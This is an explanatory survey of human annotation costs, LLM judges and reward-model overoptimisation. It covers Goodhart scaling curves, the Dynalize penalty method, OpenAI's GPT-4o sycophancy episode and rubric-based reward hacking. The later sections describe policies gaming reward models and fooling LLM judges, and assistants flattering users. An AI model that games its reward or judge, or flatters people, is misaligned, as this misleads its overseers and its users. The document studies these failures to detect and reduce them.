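- rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities (consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammaticality, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality)
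- rating every chatbot reply on the same eight qualities
- choosing the better of two conversations on each of the eight
- answering 16 yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier (the team's own method, ABC-Eval)

The chatbots date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so their scores are out of date, but the time people need to read 30 short messages has probably changed much less.

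| | Median time | Total paid | Time per label | Time per label, including the conversation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the conversation | 2.81 min | $240 | 21 s | 82 s |
| Comparison of two conversations | 4.35 min per pair | $287 (200 pairs) | 33 s | 154 s |
| Ratings of every reply | 19.94 min | $2,240 | 10 s | 14 s |
| ABC-Eval, all 16 questions | 25.60 min | $3,423 | 6 s | 8 s |
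| Holding the conversation | 8.08 min | $333 | | |

The last two columns give the time per rating. With 15 chatbot replies and eight qualities, a conversation needs 120 reply ratings, so each takes $19.94/120 = 0.17$ minutes, or 10 seconds. Rating the conversation as a whole needs only eight ratings, so each takes $2.81/8 = 0.35$ minutes, or 21 seconds. Including the 8.08 minutes that a student spent on the conversation raises these figures to 14 and 82 seconds.

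Rating whole conversations takes about one-seventh as much time per conversation but nearly six times as much per label. The figure of 154 seconds per comparison is based on using each conversation in only one pair, and reusing conversations in several pairs would lower it.

Much of the difference in time per conversation comes from the study's design. Annotators gave all eight overall ratings after one reading, but they rated replies for one quality at a time, so the 19.94 minutes cover eight readings of about 2.5 minutes each. A developer who wants only consistency labels could therefore label every reply in less time than the eight overall ratings took.

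The team kept tasks small because annotators had agreed poorly on larger ones. In the first pilot of ABC-Eval, annotators tracked up to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the second pilot, each task had at most four related labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second pilot also had more graduate annotators, which could explain some of the rise, but alpha rose among graduates alone too, from 0.39 to 0.50.

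Li and colleagues are comparing judging two long conversations with judging two replies to a single prompt. They aren't claiming that judging a conversation once costs more than judging each of its replies separately.

Whether the cost is prohibitive depends mostly on how long the conversations are. Finch and colleagues paid $1.43 per pair. At that rate, human comparisons of about 31,000 pairs, as many as MUSIC synthesised, would cost about $44,000, which a large laboratory can afford. But the students' messages averaged 11 tokens, so a conversation in this study was probably shorter than many single answers from a current assistant. If each comparison took an hour, the same number of pairs would cost $620,000 at the same wage.

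### What noise does to the price

A second annotator repeated the work on 100 of the conversations. Agreement was higher for most ABC-Eval labels than for most ratings and comparisons, which were about equally reliable.

Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each kind of label could tell apart at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot (or 32 comparisons per pair). Averaged over the eight qualities, ratings of replies separated 3.3 pairs, ratings of conversations 2.3, and comparisons 0.8. Reply ratings may lose this advantage over conversation ratings when both are given the same total time. Holding one conversation and rating its replies takes as long as holding 2.6 conversations and rating each one overall, and the additional conversations would shrink the standard error of a chatbot's average score by a factor of 1.6.

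The results for consistency matter most here, because judging it requires the history:

| Label | Pairs of chatbots separated, out of six |
|---|---|
| Consistency, comparison of conversations | 1 |
| Consistency, rating of the conversation | 2 |
| Consistency, ratings of replies | 2 |
| ABC-Eval, repeats earlier information | 3 |
| ABC-Eval, contradicts itself | 5 |

The ABC-Eval task that covers self-contradiction, contradiction of the user and repetition cost $0.87 per conversation, only 27 cents more than the eight overall ratings. For these qualities, the best value was a narrow yes-or-no question about each reply, answered by someone who had read the history. The eight overall ratings also overlapped a good deal. Because they mostly repeat one general impression, they provide less information than eight separate labels would, and each distinct label effectively takes more than 21 seconds.

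Judges agree less when questions about replies are vaguer. For the ConTurE dataset, Ghazarian and colleagues paid crowd workers $12 an hour to say whether they disliked, somewhat liked or liked each reply in 119 written dialogues. Three workers judged each reply, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.31. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, also found low agreement on ratings of overall quality, with a median correlation of 0.40 between two judges. They paid 15 cents per rating, expecting each to take 60 to 90 seconds, so a dialogue with three judges for each of ten turns cost $4.50. The chatbots in both studies are now outdated.

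The effect of noise on the number of labels is easy to calculate. Suppose policy A really produces the better conversation in a share $w$ of pairs, and an annotator picks the better conversation with probability $p$. The annotator then prefers A in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2p-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

of the pairs. If $w$ is 0.6, a perfect annotator prefers A 60% of the time, one who is right 90% of the time prefers it 58% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time only 54%. For a result $d$ away from one half to lie two standard errors from it, a study needs about $1/d^2$ pairs. That is 100 pairs with perfect labels, 156 with 90% accuracy, and 625 with 70% accuracy. At 4.35 minutes per pair, the work takes about 7, 11 or 45 hours.

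Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 58% of pairs. That much disagreement makes the study six times as expensive, which may not be obvious from the agreement rate.

Judging individual conversations requires several raters for each. By the formula used above for HelpSteer2's raters, averaging the ratings of about nine people who agree as loosely as ConTurE's workers would give a reliability of 0.8. But adding raters reduces only random errors. If most raters prefer the longer conversation whatever its quality, the average will still be biased toward length.

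The best method also depends on the difference someone wants to detect. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, with three variants. One had no minimum reply length, one was much smaller, and one was trained only on Reddit, without further training on dialogue.

In four of the methods, crowd workers chatted with the bots for six messages a side. They either rated one bot or chose between two, and did so either after every reply or at the end. The fifth method compared conversations that the bots had held with themselves. The table shows how often each method favoured the main BlenderBot on the preference question, and roughly how much work is needed to put the result two standard errors from 50%. The estimate uses the spread of results between 45-minute blocks of work, which the paper doesn't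 give for comparisons of finished chats between people and bots.

| Method | Shorter replies | Smaller model | No dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies at every turn | 67%, 1 h | 52%, 48 h | 82%, 0.4 h |
| Comparison of two self-chats | 82%, 0.2 h | 55%, 10 h | 66%, 0.4 h |
| Rating of one bot, every reply | 55%, 35 h | 59%, 9 h | 64%, 3 h |
| Rating of one bot, at the end | 58%, 9 h | 60%, 7 h | 71%, 2 h |

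No method was best for every pair of models. Comparing whole conversations worked best when the models differed in reply length, which is easiest to see across many replies. Choosing between individual replies did very well when one bot had no dialogue training, and its replies often made little sense in context. These results seem to reflect the difference between non-local and local qualities, but three pairs of models are too few to establish that.

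Ratings of a single bot also varied with the day the team collected them, so Smith and colleagues had to run all four models at the same time. Workers' final ratings depended more on later replies than on earlier ones, which makes an end-of-chat rating a poor way to detect problems near the start.

### The price of reading an agent's work

Most of the recent figures are for agents, whose runs can include well over a hundred plans, tool calls and tool outputs. For *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of errors in such runs, annotators examined every step and recorded each error's type, evidence and impact. This took about 30 minutes per run on GAIA, a set of research questions, and 40 minutes per run on SWE-bench, where agents fix software bugs. Four rounds of checking by machine learning researchers raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per run.

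Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Counsel* that annotating a SWE-bench run takes two hours, but about two thirds of that time is spent on checking. At $20 an hour, a run would cost $40 to label and check, compared with $0.60 for the overall ratings of a chat in Finch and colleagues' study. The checks changed about 5% of the reviewed steps, but *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) still found problems in the labels, including overlapping error categories, inconsistent error locations, and explanations that contradicted the marked text.

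Skilled annotators may also earn much more or less than $20. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, paid ten annotators with about a year's experience 50 yuan (roughly $7) an hour. Pisupati and colleagues used three data scientists with more than ten years' experience each, who presumably cost several times as much.

Producing the runs can take more work than judging them. The vendor that supplied *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use tasks, reported four hours of work for each of 850 human demonstrations, or 3,400 hours in total. The recordings last only 166 hours, about 12 minutes each. Annotators spent the rest on work such as designing pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which completing the wrong one counts as a failure. Language models can generate runs far more cheaply, but the vendor's annotators were not allowed to use AI.

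Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the question and on the help they get. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 graduate students in computer science to find the step where a failed run went wrong for good. The runs averaged 156 steps. When two students annotated the same run, they named the same responsible role (such as the planner) 66% of the time, but the same step only 40%. In 38% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, including those that remained ambiguous.

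Other benchmarks report much better agreement on similar questions. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on the critical step in coding runs. They were the paper's authors, and each of them handled every run of a given task with the reference solution at hand. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people independently finalised the labels on each failed run and reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. But both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may account for part of their agreement.

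If these results carry over to chats, asking readers which reply spoiled a long conversation will produce noisy labels. The person who wrote the business plan might blame the fourth reply, where the assistant first softened, while a second reader blames the ninth, where it first called the plan good. Both readers could still give the conversation the same overall score.

### LLM judges checked against people

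An LLM judge can read every conversation, so people need to check only a sample. The closest recent test to judging a whole chat is the customer-support half of *Counsel*; the other half covers data-science code. The customer-support half uses τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent talks to a simulated shopper and looks things up in a shop's systems. Pisupati and colleagues had open-weight models judge every step of the agents' runs, using only the history up to that step. Three data scientists then read the full runs and checked each flagged error.

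The strongest judge pointed to a real error in about 88% of its flags, but it also explained the error correctly in only about 65%. So in roughly a quarter of all flags, it found a real error but gave the wrong reason. For example, a judge might flag the seventh reply of the island conversation for its tone when the problem is the Sunday ferry. A reward that only counts flags would still be correct, but an assistant trained to follow the written criticism would fix the wrong thing.

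These percentages don't measure how many errors the judges missed, because the data scientists looked only at runs with at least one flag and evaluated only the flagged steps. A judge that reported only the most blatant error in each run could score 100%, yet it would probably miss gradual flattery.

Checking also took time, about 20 minutes for a support run and 30 for a coding run. The annotators agreed well, with an alpha of 0.78, but the team measured this on only 15 runs.

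Measuring missed errors requires a label for every step. *MAADBench* (2026) generates these labels with a program, because its agents solve generated puzzles in which the correct result of each action is known. Its evaluation dataset contains 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them faulty. It sets aside 20% of the actions for testing and scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random faulty action as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

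| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 models, prompted without examples | 0.54–0.60 |
| Best methods trained with 5% of the faults labelled | 0.80 |
| Best method trained on full labels (XGBoost) | 0.88 |

The prompted models did barely better than chance, and they cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors. A small set of labels made a large difference. The hardest action to check was the choice of which puzzle to attempt next, which depends on how the puzzles relate to each other, and the average detector scored 0.51 on it. Puzzle-solving agents are very different from chats, though, and the Gemma 4 models are fairly small open models.

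Finding where a failure began is harder still. On the runs in *LongRCA Bench*, five existing methods based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the exact step in 3% to 13% of cases. Zhang and colleagues designed a sixth method, which retrieves suspicious steps and then compares them with earlier instructions. It found the exact step in 24% of cases and the responsible role in 51%. Always guessing each source's most common role would have identified the right role 40% of the time. The students' 40% agreement on the step suggests that some apparent errors are matters of opinion, but it isn't a strict ceiling for these methods because experts reviewed the reference labels.

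Better models should do better than the judges in these three tests, which were all open-weight models. Pisupati and colleagues found that more capable judges and more reasoning effort both improved agreement with people, so it would be a mistake to treat 88% or 24% as a limit.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of quality than agreement between two people. In their paper on *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent runs, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report that two models gave the same label 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. That is higher than many pairs of people achieve, but two models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Averaging several judges, or distilling them into one model, doesn't remove errors they share. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relies on Claude for all its labels, with one instance per run, and Claude rated its confidence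 as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs.

### Labelling only some of the turns

Developers can also save money by having people label only selected replies. In the extreme case, raters compare just one pair of final replies per history. Skipping replies often saves less time than expected, because a rater looking for contradictions still has to read the whole conversation.

Rating one of Finch and colleagues' conversations for one quality took about 2.5 minutes. If reading it took two of those minutes, the 15 ratings took 30 seconds, or 2 seconds each. Rating only three replies would then save 24 seconds, about a sixth of the time. Letting raters skip the history would save much more, but then they couldn't see the ferry contradiction.

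Selection saves more when each label takes a lot of work, as in *TRAIL*. In *Memento No More* (2025), experts train an agent by writing hints about its typical mistakes. An expert who knew the tasks needed about five minutes to read a failed run and identify a mistake. A finished hint took 19 minutes, including the time to write instructions for a model that finds other steps with the same mistake and to check a sample of the results. All 24 hints for one set of office tasks took 7.6 hours. The model then applied them to many runs that no expert had read.

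The errors come from how the turns are chosen. Random selection is unbiased but finds few examples of rare faults. Finch and colleagues found self-contradictions in roughly 5% of replies, so sampling three random replies per conversation would yield one example in about seven conversations. Choosing replies that an LLM judge has flagged yields far more examples, but only of faults the judge can already detect. Reading only failed runs misses faults that happened to do no harm, such as a wrong ferry time that the user checked.

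### Users' own reactions

Users produce some labels for free. Ghazarian and colleagues trained a model to predict the quality of a voice assistant's replies. The label for each reply was the sentiment of the user's next utterance, on a scale from −3 to 3, plus 1 if the user continued the conversation. Nobody had to annotate the replies, so the team could use 6,215 conversations. They trained a second model on 500 conversations in which an annotator had judged every reply. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with human judgments of replies.

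| Test conversations | Trained on users' reactions | Trained on annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of the voice assistant | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Paid testers of the voice assistant | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| ConTurE, written dialogues | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The free labels did better in two of the three tests, though all the correlations are low. User sentiment averaged over a conversation had a correlation of 0.48 with an annotator's overall rating, compared with 0.50 for that annotator's own marks on the replies.

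User reactions are ambiguous, however. In early tests with sentiment from text alone, a plain "no" in answer to a question counted as negative, even when nothing was wrong with the question. Ending the conversation is also an ambiguous signal, since users may stop talking because their problem is solved. Developers could correct for some of these cases with a small annotated sample.

Flattery is a more serious problem because it works by pleasing the user. In the conversation about the business plan, the user probably sounds happier each time the assistant softens its verdict, so each softer verdict gets a better label than the honest reply at the start. A larger sample of users would only reinforce the model's preference for the softer verdicts. Feedback after the outcome, as in Liang and colleagues' study, corrects some of this, but unlike the user's reactions during the conversation, it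 isn't free to collect.

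## How learned reward models fail when a policy is trained on them

A reward model that overrates some replies and underrates others can still give fair average scores over many conversations, because the errors roughly cancel. Training a policy on those scores makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The errors then no longer cancel, because the policy learns to produce overrated replies as well as good ones.

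### Why selection favours errors

Suppose the quality of a policy's replies to one prompt varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A random reply has an average error of zero. The highest-scoring of 16 replies scores about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that is quality. If quality $V$ and error $X$ are both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a reply with score $s$ is

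$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stronger selection still improves quality, but by less than it raises the scores.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds. Longer answers may also have been better only because they tended to be more informative, in which case the policy can add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues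 saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

### The curves from 2022

Tracking true quality through a long training run would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained much smaller reward models on 90% of those pairs, and then optimised GPT-3 policies against the small models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

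With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the errors catch up. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

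$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{a}{2b}, \quad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}; \qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \quad R^* = b\,d^*_{\text{RL}}.$$

The table uses made-up constants, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ and $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.24$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-$n$ | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
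| 4 | **1.00** | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 20 | −0.53 | **1.08** |

Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gold reward is 0.90 with 16 samples, 1.00 at the peak, and 0.66 with 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 20 nats, and its gold reward stays above the starting value until about 148 nats. The constants were chosen to match the study's finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A limit of 10 nats can therefore be too loose for best-of-$n$ and too tight for reinforcement learning.

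Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The curves are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and the exact constants don't carry over, but their shape has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold reward. Skipping the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization. Correcting for length didn't fix it either,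 and may have made it worse.

Another idea is to collect new labels during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current replies. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each of $k$ rounds and the distances $d$ add up, the formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k),$$

which moves the peak from $d^*$ to $k\,d^*$. In the example, four rounds would move it from 4.5 to 18 and make it four times as high. That is surely too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues caution that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

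### How much optimisation the labels can support

The 2022 study didn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and at most $K$ nats of KL divergence, the average gain in quality can't exceed

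$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ gives the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in training. The limit from $M$ follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies. The labels give no information about any other reply, so choosing one gives no expected improvement. The best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

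If every reply is relevant ($p = 1$), 30,000 comparisons support a gain of at most $4.7\sigma$, and optimising beyond 11 nats can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to $5.2\sigma$, which is only 10% higher. So developers can't expect to avoid overoptimisation just by buying more labels of the same kind.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But the assumption that replies are independent seems too pessimistic. Real reward models generalise, so a label on one self-contradictory reply can teach the model about others. Generalisation can also go wrong, as it does with length.

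### Why a KL penalty is not enough

The standard remedy is the KL penalty. In the 2022 experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful, but a developer still has to know where to stop, and outside such experiments there is no gold reward to show where the peak is.

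The distance from the original policy can also be misleading. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scoring errors with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than exponentially. It proves that a policy can then raise its average score without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy.

For example, suppose the original policy writes a reply with a score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that only errors produce such scores. A new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ and keeps all other probabilities in proportion.

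| Threshold $t$ | Probability, original policy | Probability, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | More than 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | More than 10 |

In the last row, the new policy gives the same kind of reply as before 99,999 times out of 100,000. Users would hardly notice a difference, and average quality is practically unchanged, but the average score rises by more than 10 points with very little KL divergence. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

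Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty improves quality without limit. But errors usually aren't independent of quality. In the length example, the error grows as the answer gets worse.

The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The tests covered only two fairly small models, so later models could behave differently. A score with an upper limit rules out this particular failure.

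Ordinary overoptimisation can occur without heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, an error of 0.2 points made a stock phrase several times as common. A small error on nearly every prompt can do more damage than a rare large one.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues published a detailed example of such errors and a method, Dynalize, for penalising them during training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks.

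In the counselling task, the reward model learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and a benchmark of mental health conversations, MindEval, independently measured quality. In MindEval, one language model plays the patient for ten turns, and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the writing task, the reward model learned from human preferences between short stories, and the EQ-Bench Creative Writing benchmark rated the policy's stories from 0 to 100.

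| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the benchmark scores peaked and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly all the stories in the writing task contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The reward model didn't score the policy's private reasoning, but the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from still rose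 from 1% to 59%.

The counselling policy developed other faults besides a verbal tic. In one example, a patient says that he met his wife after her dentist's appointment and that they had ice cream. The policy asks what she was like "on that first date", then offers to talk about his family or something else instead. About half of the total fall in MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which covers using natural language and avoiding formulaic replies. The score on that criterion dropped from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52, while the other four fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

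Dynalize keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, since those are the ones that training reinforces. It can then propose a penalty, such as one for asking several questions at once, if it finds the habit in replies to at least two prompts. Another check rejects proposals that overlap with an existing penalty. A smaller language model then checks every reply, and the reward becomes

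$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply}).$$

Suppose a reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks three questions. If the penalties for both are active, its reward falls to 0.4, below that of a reply that scores 0.9 and has neither fault. A penalty stays active until no sampled reply triggers it.

Dynalize found 20 bad habits in counselling and 15 in writing. Without penalties, more than 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the 20, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while common ones persisted at a low rate. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew as fast as it did without Dynalize until the method added a specific penalty for it, so the method can only react to habits that have already spread.

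Like any reward for single replies, a fixed penalty can't keep a habit at a chosen frequency. The new feature is that the model proposing the penalties reads many replies together, so it can notice habits that aren't visible in any single reply.

The team also tested two plausible remedies. In the first, the policy wrote up to four replies in longer conversations with a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies and it could in principle penalize the repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell. Judging whole conversations might still help, because the reward in this test was an average of scores for single replies, which can miss a fault that builds up over the conversation.

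In the other test, the team used the bad habits to improve the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which the preferred reply scored well and triggered no penalty while the rejected one triggered at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so examples, then restarted policy training with it. The benchmark score declined again, and most of the bad habits were different this time. Accuracy on held-out preferences had hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it gave no indication of how either reward model would perform in policy training.

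Dynalize also did better in both of these settings, but it seems to slow overoptimisation more than stop it. In both tasks its final score was lower than its best. The penalties also rely on an LLM judge, which a policy trained for longer could learn to get around too.

The counselling results are difficult to check independently because the training conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary. Several authors, including the lead author, work at Sword Health, which has a commercial interest in this kind of assistant. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other language models agreed on the ranking when they rated the same conversations. No psychologists rated the final policies. The writing task, which uses a public dataset and reward model, showed the same pattern.

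### When people prefer the fault

The preference for "galactic" is probably an accident of the reward model, and few readers would share it. Other biases come from the labels. If people prefer the more flattering of two replies, a more accurate reward model will reward flattery more reliably. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not capture this effect, because the labels in their experiments are correct by definition.

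Length bias can arise because people prefer longer replies or because a reward model exaggerates a mild preference for them. Better guidelines don't necessarily fix this, since the English reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* favoured long replies despite guidelines to the contrary. Flattery is harder to correct with labels, because the labeller is often the person being flattered.

This happened to OpenAI on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised users' ideas, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and explained what had gone wrong in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

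According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and it changed how the model used memory and fresher data. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that user ratings can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the post doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

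An example with invented numbers, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 lower than an honest one, and the user ratings score it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher, so training now rewards flattery even though nobody decided that it should.

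OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release tests didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch the update based on the positive results.

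The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured whether people liked the model, which is close to what the thumbs-up signal had trained the model to achieve. A test can reveal overoptimisation only if it measures something the reward doesn't. For flattery, a test could check whether the assistant's verdict on a business plan changes when the user presents the plan as their own, or track how the user's decisions turn out.

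### Fooling the judge

Replacing the learned score with a rubric only partly avoids these problems. A rubric's reward can't go above 1, which rules out the unlimited scores that heavy tails allow. But a policy can still exploit the mistakes of the LLM judge that applies the rubric.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how often this happens. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

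| | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science, measured against the majority of the three models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, which covers only newly credited criteria and counts an error only when all three models disagree with the judge. Still, the comparison suggests that a judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how much of the later improvement will be real.

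The judges mostly erred by giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assuming the answer made a claim it didn't, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. For example, if a criterion requires the assistant to say when the ferry departs and that it doesn't run on Sundays, an answer with only the departure time might pass. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same.

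Performance on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas performance with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. A better judge helps, and part of the problem comes from using an old, cheap model to score millions of replies.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge. In ordinary training, several biases act at once and are hard to separate. With a planted bias, the researchers can reproduce a policy's exploitation of it and identify when that begins. They study how easily a policy discovers each bias and how far it can exploit it, and have also tried using an AI agent to detect the onset of exploitation from training logs.

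In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria when computing the reward at each training step. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the reward at the steps where that criterion is missing. GPT-4o-mini judged replies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, evaluated the policy on other benchmarks.

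Without dropout, the stronger judge's score followed the usual pattern of rising and then falling. On medical questions, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length.

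Leaving out half of the criteria reduced the decline in science to 16.4 points, which is still large. It makes sense that dropout only softens the problem, because over many steps each criterion keeps the same relative influence. Dropout mainly makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, which Yang and colleagues offer only as a likely explanation for the benefit.

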